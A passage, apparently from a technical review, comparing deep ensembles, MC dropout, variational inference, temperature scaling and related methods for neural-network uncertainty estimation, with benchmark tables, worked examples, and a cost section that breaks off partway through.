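In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how the methods behave as inputs move away from the training data. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then scored both on 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 corruptions at five intensities). For a third task, predicting clicks on online adverts from 37 million records, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random values. They also used rotated digits, newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics and DNA from unfamiliar bacteria.

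Their ensembles had ten members. On images and adverts, the dropout and variational methods averaged 128 samples. Some versions applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer only. Another rival was temperature scaling, a cheap correction to one trained network. It divides the network's raw outputs z by a number T before they become probabilities:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T).$$

T is fitted to held-out data, and a value above 1 makes the forecasts less confident. This temperature acts on the outputs and is different from the temperature of a cold posterior. The table gives the median over the shifted versions of each test set.

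| Method | Log-likelihood loss: CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Adverts | Calibration error: CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.120 | 2.912 | 0.788 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 2.837 | 0.829 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 2.446 | 0.552 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| MC dropout | 0.771 | 3.046 | 0.577 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
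| Dropout, last layer | 1.086 | 2.858 | 0.600 | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 | – | 7.479 | 0.064 | – | 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer | 1.158 | 3.504 | 0.633 | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.127 |

The ensemble had the lowest negative log-likelihood on all three tasks, but MC dropout had lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 and the adverts. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images but fell behind as the corruption grew, because the best temperature for clean images is too low for corrupted ones. On the adverts it did worse than no correction. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five members, although adding more, up to 50, still helped a little.

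In two cases, another method had a better Brier score than the ensemble. On rotated digits, variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score under heavy shift. On the adverts, dropout overtook the ensemble once more than 60% of the entries were random. The ensemble was also overconfident on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, where fewer than 65% of its predictions above 90% confidence were right.

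Variational inference looks weak here partly because it was hard to train. Ovadia and colleagues had no result for it on ImageNet. To make it work on CIFAR-10, they gave Gaussian weights to only one layer in each block and removed batch normalisation, so its score is for a somewhat different network. The 2017 and 2019 papers that established the reputation of deep ensembles tested the variational methods of their time, which have improved since.

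### Why temperature scaling changes the ranking

Ovadia and colleagues treated temperature scaling as an alternative to ensembles. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argue that temperature scaling should be applied to every method, including ensembles, before log-likelihoods are compared on unshifted data.

Temperature scaling can reverse a ranking of classifiers by negative log-likelihood. For example, classifier A is right on 80% of two-class questions and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Classifier B is right on 75% and always gives 0.75. Their negative log-likelihoods are 0.640 and 0.562, so B looks better. Dividing A's logits by a temperature of 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.80 and its negative log-likelihood to 0.500. Scaling can't improve B, whose confidence already matches its accuracy,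 so A now ranks first. B originally ranked first only because A was overconfident, which one fitted parameter can correct.

Ashukha and colleagues found that temperature scaling can reverse a comparison. On ImageNet, test-time augmentation, in which each ensemble member sees a different random crop of the image, raised the ensemble's accuracy but worsened its raw log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the augmented ensemble was better on log-likelihood too. On CIFAR-10, one ordinary network with temperature scaling came close to variational inference, MC dropout and a Laplace approximation on three of four architectures. Most of those methods' apparent advantage over a single network therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling can do without Bayesian inference.

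The calibrated log-likelihood is the log-likelihood at the best temperature, T. It can be computed without a separate validation set by splitting the test set in half, fitting T on one half, scoring the other, swapping the halves, and averaging over five random splits. Its drawback is that it depends heavily on accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95.

Two other common scores were less reliable for comparing methods. A calibration measure designed to improve on the usual one ranked methods differently depending on its bins and threshold. The AUROC for detecting a model's own errors cannot be used to rank models, because each model makes different errors and so faces a different detection problem. This problem does not arise when detecting unfamiliar inputs, because every model has to separate the same two sets of images.

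### The deep ensemble equivalent

A gain of 0.02 in log-likelihood can be large on one dataset and trivial on another. Ashukha and colleagues therefore expressed each method's score as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. If CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the equivalent of method m with k samples is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\},$$

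with straight lines drawn between whole numbers of networks so that l can be a fraction.

Although the 2017 ImageNet scores lack temperature scaling, they can illustrate how to convert a rival's score into an equivalent number of networks. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 0.959 with one network, 0.867 with two, 0.836 with three and 0.818 with four. A hypothetical rival that reaches 0.850 by averaging 50 samples would be equivalent to 2 + (0.867 − 0.850)/(0.867 − 0.836), or about 2.5 networks. If 100 samples lower its score only to 0.849, its equivalent rises by just 0.03. Its curve has gone flat because the extra samples give it almost no new predictions to average.

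Going from nine networks to ten improved the 2017 score by only 0.002, so a tiny change in a strong method's score can shift its equivalent ensemble size by one network. A method worse than a single network still gets an equivalent size of 1.

To draw the curves, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1,024 in all, and 50 on ImageNet. The rivals fell into three groups:

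- **Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD** raise and lower the learning rate repeatedly during one run and keep weights from each cycle. They came closest to deep ensembles. On CIFAR their equivalent grew almost in proportion to the number of samples. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles soon levelled off, probably because of poor settings.
- **SWAG and fast geometric ensembling**, which collect weights around one solution, levelled off early. Dozens of samples were worth a handful of networks.
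- **MC dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation** did worst, and in the CIFAR-10 comparison above they were worth little more than one network.

The reliability of comparing a method to an equivalent number of separately trained networks depends on how well those networks were trained. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots performed as well as 100 separately trained networks, but Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate networks had not trained for long enough.

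The comparison also fixes the number of forward passes per prediction. The methods rank differently when compared by training epochs on CIFAR. Methods that collect snapshots matched deep ensembles with a half to a fifth as many epochs, but could need up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction.

On ImageNet, test-time augmentation, which averages one network's predictions over many random crops, came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of passes. Dropout, variational inference and Laplace did about as well as one augmented network on every dataset when they used the same augmentation. Bayesian papers that omit this baseline can credit their method with a gain that a few random crops would also provide.

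### Realistic shifts and large pretrained models

Seligmann and colleagues extended the comparison to newer methods and more realistic tests. Besides measuring distances from the HMC samples, they tested large convolutional and transformer networks on WILDS datasets, which contain real distribution shifts, such as a new hospital or region, rather than artificial corruption. They also reported a signed calibration error, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

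The most consistent finding in these benchmarks is that ensembles of single-mode approximations, such as several SWAG solutions from separate runs, generally predict better and are better calibrated than one such approximation. The exception was fine-tuning large pretrained language models, where ensembling did not help as it usually does. Variational inference on the last layer gave the best accuracy by a large margin, and SWAG had the best calibration. Ensembling likely helped less because all the members start from the same pretrained weights, so random initialization varies only the small part of the network that is new, and a deep ensemble loses its main source of variety.

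The NeurIPS 2021 competition described earlier does not show whether a single SWAG or variational solution can replace an ensemble, because its leading entries, including the winning IVON ensemble, all approximated several modes.

### Variational inference at about the cost of Adam

IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, is the strongest recent argument for variational inference. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* set out to refute the belief that the method fails on large networks. IVON fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, with mean m and variance σ². Leaving out some corrections for stability, each training step does the following:

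1. Draw weights θ from the current Gaussian and compute the gradient ĝ there on a small batch.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
3. Update running averages g and h of the gradient and the curvature.
4. Move the mean by −α(g + δm)/(h + δ), and set σ² = 1/(N(h + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate, δ the strength of weight decay and N the number of training examples. The second step estimates curvature from a gradient that training already needs. If the loss is ½aθ², the gradient is aθ, and the average of aθ(θ − m)/σ² over draws of θ is exactly the curvature, a. Where the loss curves sharply, the last step gives a narrow Gaussian and a smaller update.

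IVON and Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, both compute one gradient per step and keep two running averages for each weight. IVON replaces Adam's average of squared gradients with h and computes the variance from h, whereas older variational methods train the means and variances as two sets of parameters. Averaging predictions over ten draws takes ten passes, as many as a ten-member ensemble needs. Users can also predict with the mean alone, which takes one pass.

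IVON matched or outperformed Adam when training GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch, with better predictive uncertainty and nearly the same amount of computation. In follow-up work, Cong and colleagues (2024) used IVON to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight language model by training only a small set of added parameters, and reported better accuracy and calibration than with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

These results refute the old claim that variational inference cannot train large networks. They are weaker evidence against ensembles, because they compare IVON with a single network trained by Adam rather than with several. When researchers have compared IVON with ensembles, the better method has depended on the question. IVON came closer to HMC than a plain deep ensemble did in the tests by Seligmann and colleagues. On the tabular networks described earlier, ensembling improved the log score more than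 IVON did at every network size. Researchers can also combine the two, as the competition winner did, so they need to choose only when the budget allows a single training run.

### Pulse signals

Recent evaluations in applied fields are less favourable to ensembles than the image benchmarks. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight techniques on pulse signals from optical sensors like those in smartwatches. One task was to estimate blood pressure from ten-second segments of signal, with about 420,000 segments for training. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score for systolic pressure, in millimetres of mercury. This score compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, and lower is better.

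| Test patients | Network | One network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | ResNet | 6.63 | 5.99 | 6.18 |
| Also in the training data | AlexNet | 7.48 | 7.29 | 7.27 |
| New | ResNet | 8.81 | 8.85 | 8.71 |
| New | AlexNet | 8.75 | 8.78 | 8.72 |

MC dropout was clearly best in the first row, with a mean absolute error of 8.38 against 8.64 for the ensemble. For new patients, the ensemble was best, but by a margin too small to matter in a clinic, and dropout was slightly worse than a single network. All the methods did poorly on new patients, with errors of about 12.4, compared with 14.9 for always predicting the median.

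The other task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who were not in the training data. Recalibration mattered more than the choice between dropout and ensembles. For the ResNet, the negative log-likelihood was 1.169 with one network, 1.053 with dropout and 0.973 with the ensemble. Recalibrating with temperature scaling cut the ensemble's score to 0.692 and dropout's to 0.691. Predicting 50% for every recording would score 0.693, so even the recalibrated probabilities were barely better than that by this measure, although the ensemble ranked recordings fairly well (an AUROC of 0.86).

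Averages also hid poor calibration on the recordings that matter most, those with the arrhythmia. The uncorrected ResNet ensemble had a calibration error of 0.186 on these recordings, compared with 0.013 on those without the arrhythmia and 0.074 overall. Bench and colleagues ran each technique with one setting and a dropout rate of only 5%, and caution that other settings could change the ranking.

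### Turbulence models

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* trained networks to reproduce a known formula that represents small-scale turbulence in flow simulations. The formula has no noise, so the true answer is available everywhere. The networks had 963 weights, few enough for variational inference to use a Gaussian with all the correlations between weights. The paper compared this method with an ensemble of 40 networks, MC dropout and an exact Gaussian process. To test extrapolation, it trained the models on one side of a boundary in the input space and tested them on both sides. The table gives RMSE.

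| Training data | Gaussian process | Ensemble | Variational inference | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.00002 | 0.00046 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 |
| One side only | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Other side only | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.059 |

The Gaussian process was the most accurate in every test, by a factor of about 20 when the data covered the whole range, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, which makes it impractical for large datasets. Variational inference beat the ensemble in one extrapolation test and had twice the ensemble's error in the other. The paper attributes the better result to a lucky starting point.

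The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood in both extrapolation tests, ahead of even the Gaussian process, though it was overconfident near the edge of its training data. MC dropout had by far the worst because its dropout rate of 0.1% left almost no spread between forward passes, so its score reflects that setting at least as much as the method.

### Calibrating the two uncertainties separately

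Temperature scaling raises or lowers an ensemble's total uncertainty as a whole. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that an ensemble can overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part at the same time. How much the members disagree depends on choices such as batch size and weight decay, which people normally make for accuracy. Their method leaves the trained members alone and fits two numbers to validation data. If member m has raw outputs zₘ with average z̄, the corrected forecast is

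$$\bar p(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar z(x)+c_2\,z_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant c₁ is a temperature for every member, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the members' distances from their average.

Suppose an ensemble has two members and predicts one of two classes. At a familiar input, the members' raw outputs for the first class, measured relative to the second, are 1.9 and 2.1, and the averaged probability is 0.88. At an unfamiliar input, the outputs are 1 and 3, and the averaged probability is 0.84. Doubling the spread (c₂ = 2, c₁ = 1) leaves the first forecast at 0.88 and lowers the second to 0.74. A single temperature applied to both forecasts that lowered the second to 0.74 would also lower the first to 0.78.

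Heiss and colleagues tested this method mainly on text classification, using full and reduced versions of six datasets. They selected ensembles of five and 50 from a large pool of fine-tuned language models. The members could differ in architecture and settings, so these were not deep ensembles in the strict sense. The method lowered negative log-likelihood by up to 15% relative to the best existing calibration method. On most datasets, five members with two fitted constants beat 50 members with temperature scaling.

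A few minutes of extra computation can improve a plain ensemble, and fitting one additional number can help more than making the ensemble ten times larger. This also matters for the Bayesian reading, because the best c₂ would be close to 1 if the members' spread were already right for prediction. The gains suggest that c₂ is often not close to 1, at least for ensembles of this kind.

### Which rankings hold

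For networks trained from scratch, a deep ensemble almost always beats a single network of the same design on proper scores, and it usually beats dropout, Laplace and older variational methods given the same number of passes. This held for photographs, newsgroup posts, advert clicks and DNA. The margin can vanish when members share pretrained weights, or when the test patients are unlike the training patients and every method does badly. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "gold standard" in their 2026 survey, but this is a qualitative rating across families of methods and is broader than the measurements support.

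Variational inference ranks much less consistently. It came first on rotated digits and last on adverts, and it did better than the ensemble in one version of a turbulence problem and worse in another. Much of this variation comes from the optimiser and the settings, so an old benchmark in which variational inference lost is weak evidence about IVON.

The ranking of methods also depends on the score. The 2017 ensemble beat a rival on log-likelihood but lost to it on RMSE. The 2019 ensemble won on log-likelihood, but dropout had lower calibration error on two of three tasks. Comparisons of raw log-likelihood are the least reliable, because fitting a single temperature can reverse them. On shifted data, comparisons made after scaling with a temperature fitted to clean examples are also inconclusive, so it is useful to report results both before and after scaling.

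A method's rank in these benchmarks is a poor guide to how well it approximates Bayesian inference. Ashukha and colleagues put MC dropout in the weakest group by predictive score, but Seligmann and colleagues found it closer to the HMC samples than a deep ensemble was. The two studies used different networks and training, so the comparison between them is not controlled.

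## Comparisons with a single larger network

The benchmarks mostly compared an ensemble with other methods applied to networks of about the same size. An ensemble can also be compared with a single larger network, which does not average over weights. If the larger network scores as well, the ensemble's good scores don't require a Bayesian explanation.

### A guarantee that needs no posterior

In the earlier example, two members assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their averaged forecast had a log loss of 0.357, while the members' own log losses averaged 0.399. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of an averaged forecast is never higher than the mean log loss of its members, however they were trained.

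For the Brier score the size of the gain has a simple form:

$$\frac1M\sum_m B(p_m,y)-B(\bar p,y)=\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(k)\big].$$

The two members in the example score 0.02 and 0.50, a mean of 0.26, while their averaged prediction scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the two classes, 0.04 for each.

Convexity guarantees only that the ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average, so its best member can still beat it. In this example, the member that gave 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105, lower than the ensemble's. Over a whole test set, deep ensembles tend to beat all their members in practice. McAfee and Barnes found this with ensembles of 100, where the gain levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. But a larger network can also beat the average small one, so convexity gives no reason to prefer the ensemble to it.

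### Networks matched for score

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that predicted equally well. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, each had a Brier score of about 0.084. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, both scored about 0.210.

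The two approaches also helped on largely the same images. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as they would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of equal quality. Since an ensemble's improvement in Brier score equals the variance among its members, they concluded that this variance estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

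They next tested the common explanation for ensembles' good uncertainty estimates, that members disagree more on unfamiliar data. For a forecast p, let U(p) = 1 − Σp², which is zero when the forecast puts all its probability on one class. The ensemble's U is the members' average U plus the variance of their forecasts. In the example, the members' U values are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34, and adding the variance of 0.08 gives the ensemble's 0.42.

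Ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet showed more variance between their members' predictions on shifted images. The difference almost disappeared between images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The members disagreed more because each network had individually become less certain, which a single network's output would also reveal. In a separate check, exact Bayesian inference gave more variance on shifted data even after a similar adjustment, so Abe and colleagues advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples. They take no position on whether the ensemble's average prediction approximates the Bayesian average.

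The results for robustness were similar. Among single networks, accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts accuracy on shifted data, and a method is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted data than this relationship predicts. The comparison used 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks and ensembles of four networks. The ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as the single networks for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and one measure of calibration. An ensemble therefore does better under shift than one of its members, as Ovadia and colleagues found, but no better than a single network that matches it on ordinary data.

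All these shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about detecting objects of an unknown kind. Disagreement among members was more informative in a 2025 climate study. McAfee and Barnes trained networks on simulated climate from 1850 to 1949 to predict El Niño up to 24 months ahead, then tested them on simulations running to 2098. Disagreement rose reliably as the climate moved away from the training period. The members' average entropy, the usual aleatoric measure, became less reliable and gave only a weak signal. The ensemble's advantage over its average member grew with the shift, but this comparison doesn't show how a single larger network would have done.

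### Training for more disagreement

An ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus the gain from their disagreement. One might therefore improve an ensemble by making its members disagree more. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles to test this, using four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement. One of them minimises

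$$\ell(\bar p,y)+(1+\gamma)\Big[\frac1M\sum_m\ell(p_m,y)-\ell(\bar p,y)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the gain from disagreement. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a negative γ encourages disagreement and a positive γ discourages it.

The effect depended on the size of the member networks. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. Discouraging disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with γ = −0.5 and 70.16% with γ = −0.9.

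Large classifiers are right and confident about most images, and on those images disagreement between members can only increase the loss. If four members all give the true class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. Lowering one member's probability to 0.59 raises the loss to 0.117. To help, the training method would have to push members apart only on inputs they get wrong, which can't be identified in advance for new data. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and large regression ensembles did sometimes benefit from being trained to disagree.

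Abe and colleagues found the same trade-off when they chose members from a pool of trained networks with many architectures. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. This fits D'Angelo and Fortuin's result on CIFAR-10, where repulsion between outputs increased disagreement and lowered accuracy. Under the Bayesian argument, members should represent different plausible functions, but that is not a reason to maximise their disagreement.

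### Disagreement relative to error

The convexity argument does not apply to accuracy, because classification error is not a convex loss. Suppose three classifiers vote on two-class questions, all three are right on 70% of them, and exactly two are wrong on the rest. Their average error rate is 20%, but the majority vote's is 30%. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) rule out such cases with a condition they call competence, which held in all the settings they checked. Under this condition, a majority vote is never worse than the average member.

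They then bound the gain with a ratio. Let DER be the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate, and let EIR be the fraction of the average error that voting removes. With K classes,

$$\mathrm{EIR}\le\mathrm{DER}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{EIR}\ge 2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\mathrm{DER}-3+\frac4K.$$

For two classes, the lower bound on the fraction of errors that voting removes is DER − 1, where DER is the members' disagreement rate divided by their error rate. If members err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 5%, DER is 0.5 and voting can remove at most half the errors. If they disagree on 15%, DER is 1.5 and voting removes at least half.

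In experiments, the ratio dropped once the members were large enough to fit their training data perfectly. For ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10, it fell below 1 only after that point, and often soon after. It was also below 1 for an ensemble of 25 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on all seven tasks tested, and the gains from ensembling were small. Random forests kept a high ratio, because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data.

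Theisen and colleagues also computed the ratio for the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews. It was above 1 for both, and averaging helped a great deal. Posterior samples do not fit the training data perfectly, because they spread around the peaks of the posterior. Fully trained ensemble members lie near those peaks, so averaging them helps less. Ensemble members therefore differ measurably from the posterior samples they are meant to approximate, although this comparison concerns individual members and not the final averages.

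### An infinite ensemble as one wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain why ensembles resemble larger networks using a simplified model, the random-feature model. This is a network whose hidden units, or features, keep their random starting weights while training changes only the output weights. Each ensemble member has more features (D) than training examples (N) and trains on squared error without a penalty. Gradient descent starting from zero output weights finds the smallest output weights that fit the data exactly.

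They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many features. The theorem assumes that the features do not have heavy tails and that any N of them suffice to fit the data. ReLU units violate the second assumption, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to them satisfy it. Each member's prediction is the infinitely wide model's prediction plus an error due to that member's random features, and the proof relies on this error averaging to zero.

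These assumptions do not guarantee exact equality, as a case with one training example shows. The target is 1, and each feature is type A or type B with equal probability. Type A has the value 1 at both the training and test inputs. Type B has the value 2 at the training input and 0 at the test input. The smallest-weight solution for a member predicts Σab/Σa², where a and b are each feature's values at the training and test inputs. With two features per member, the prediction is 1 for two of type A, 0.2 for one of each and 0 for two of type B, so the ensemble average is 0.35. The infinitely wide model predicts 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With ten features per member, the ensemble average is 0.22.

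The difference therefore shrinks quickly as members get wider. It is zero if the features are Gaussian, as in earlier work, and it did not show up in Dern and colleagues' simulation with 200 features and six training examples. In practice, averaging many wide members still does much the same as widening one. Dern and colleagues also prove that a small penalty on the weights changes this only slightly.

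The theorem changes the meaning of ensemble variance. If the average member is the infinitely wide model, the variance among members is their expected squared distance from that model, which is how much a prediction would change with more capacity. For Gaussian features it equals

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1}.$$

Here ‖h∞‖² measures the size of the fitted function, and r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. The ensemble then ranks inputs by uncertainty in exactly the same order as the Gaussian process, but its variances are on the wrong scale. With 100 training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the ensemble variance by a factor of about 19, although the data and the Bayesian uncertainty are unchanged. For other features even the ranking can be wrong, and in simulations with ReLU features the two variances had clearly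 different shapes.

In this theory, every member starts as the zero function, so the members disagree only because each has finitely many features. Ordinary wide networks start as random functions and keep part of that initial function far from the data, which caused the disagreement in the infinite-width formulas. An actual ensemble can have both kinds of variance, but the theorem covers only the variance from finite features.

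### Shrinking disagreement in larger networks

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins by grouping trained networks into several ensembles and treating each ensemble as a single member of a larger one. As the groups grow, their averages converge to the same forecast and the disagreement between groups vanishes, even though the networks within each group still disagree. For example, if trained networks give an event a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 equally often, the disagreement is 0.102 nats among single networks but only about 0.01 among averages of ten. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way, and that an ensemble of wide networks therefore behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

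Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on pictures of house numbers shrank towards zero and became a slightly worse signal that the pictures were unfamiliar. He then trained ensembles of ten small networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same, while disagreement fell on digits, pictures of clothing and house numbers. Detection of the clothing pictures still improved slightly with width, so disagreement remained useful for ranking inputs even as it shrank. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first reported this decline, found much worse detection in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

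To test the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from the widest one by masking different parts of its weights. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. This is weak evidence that the wide network contained hidden uncertainty, because he chose the masks partly to make the ten networks differ. He describes the result as consistent with implicit averaging but not proof of it.

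Kirsch also suggests, more tentatively, a link to infinite-width theory, in which he takes all networks to converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. That holds only if the starting function is negligible. With the usual random start, the formulas of Lee, Xiao and colleagues leave a nonzero covariance, which was 0.92 at the test input in the earlier ReLU example. The measurements therefore support the decline in disagreement better than this explanation does.

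Networks may disagree less because they have become more accurate, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which uses networks in place of engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a related criticism of credal methods, which turn an ensemble's forecasts into a set of plausible distributions. These methods can improve the uncertainty estimate, but the uncertainty they capture still comes only from the random starting weights.

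The main recent counterargument comes from Jain and Bates, who found that variation between training seeds was the larger part of epistemic uncertainty in most of their tests. If that variation shrinks as networks get wider but the uncertainty from the data sample does not, an ensemble of wider networks would capture a smaller share of the total.

### Predictions for several inputs at once

All the scores so far grade one prediction at a time. Take two coins, one known to be fair and another that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of 0.25, while the other can only give two heads or two tails. Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible in 100 flips. Using only the fair coin gives 50 on average, while starting with the other coin and switching to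 the fair one if the first flip is tails gives about 75.

An ensemble's joint forecast for τ inputs is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_m\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_t\mid x_t).$$

A single larger network can match an ensemble on scores computed one input at a time and still differ from it in joint predictions. For example, if one ensemble member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 at each of two inputs and another gives it 0.5 at each, the ensemble's probability that both labels are the first class is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. A single network that gives the average, 0.7, at each input has a joint probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, because a standard network with one output per input treats the labels as independent, however large it is.

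*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measured whether this advantage appears in practice. It generated two-class problems from random neural networks, so the true function was a draw from a known prior and exact Bayesian inference would have the best expected score. This removes the main objection to using benchmark scores to measure closeness to the posterior. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities for one input and for ten at once, where lower is better.

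| Method | Accuracy | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score nearly the same on one input, but their scores on ten inputs differ clearly. The plain ensemble gained almost nothing over a single network. Adding the untrained random functions from Osband's 2018 method reduced the ensemble's loss by about a quarter, mostly when there were few training examples. These functions make the ensemble's members differ where the data do not constrain them.

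The joint score also predicted how well the methods made decisions. Osband and colleagues had each method choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions by drawing one model from its approximate posterior and taking the action that this model rated best. MCMC was far too slow to include. The rewards lost correlated strongly with the score for ten inputs but not significantly with the score for one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same strong link between joint predictions and decisions.

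These problems had two-dimensional inputs, and the test loses its power in higher dimensions because ten random inputs are seldom related. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) therefore draw two inputs at random and sample the ten from those two, so that related inputs recur. On real datasets, the methods again had similar ordinary scores after tuning but quite different joint scores, and results on the synthetic problems predicted the ranking by joint score well.

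### Consequences for the Bayesian account

The comparisons with larger networks weaken Wilson and Izmailov's argument that the benchmark wins of ensembles over variational inference support Bayesian methods. Convexity guarantees part of the gain over an average member without any posterior, and a single larger network can reach the same scores without averaging, on largely the same images and with the same robustness. The comparisons also weaken the case for reading members' disagreement as the width of a posterior. The amount of disagreement depends on network width even when the data do not change, and in the Neural Testbed it contained little of the joint information that a good posterior approximation has.

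These results do not change the measured agreement with HMC, which concerns the averaged forecast and not its score. In that experiment, the ensemble was much closer to the posterior predictive than a single network of the same size. Equal accuracy does not show whether a larger network would come equally close. The results also do not count against Bayesian averaging itself. The sampler designed to reach the posterior had the best joint score in the Neural Testbed, so the plain ensemble did poorly there because it failed to approximate the posterior well.

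## The cost of an ensemble in training, memory and prediction

If a single larger network can match an ensemble's scores, the choice between them depends largely on the resources each requires. These are the computation and time needed for training, the memory needed for the weights, and the computation needed for each prediction. Which matters most depends on the use. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) gives examples from factories. A classifier at a sorting station has to keep up with the conveyor belt, a mobile device mounted above the belt has limited computing power, and long training runs are hard to justify on financial and environmental grounds.

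An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much memory as one network, and M times as much computation for both training and prediction. Training need not take longer, because the members do not communicate and can train at the same time on separate machines.

### Five copies of ResNet-50

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights and needs about 4.1 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to classify one image. Training commonly takes 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Training on an image once takes roughly three times the computation of classifying it, because computing the gradients takes about twice as long as computing the output.

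| Cost | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation (multiply-adds) | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ |
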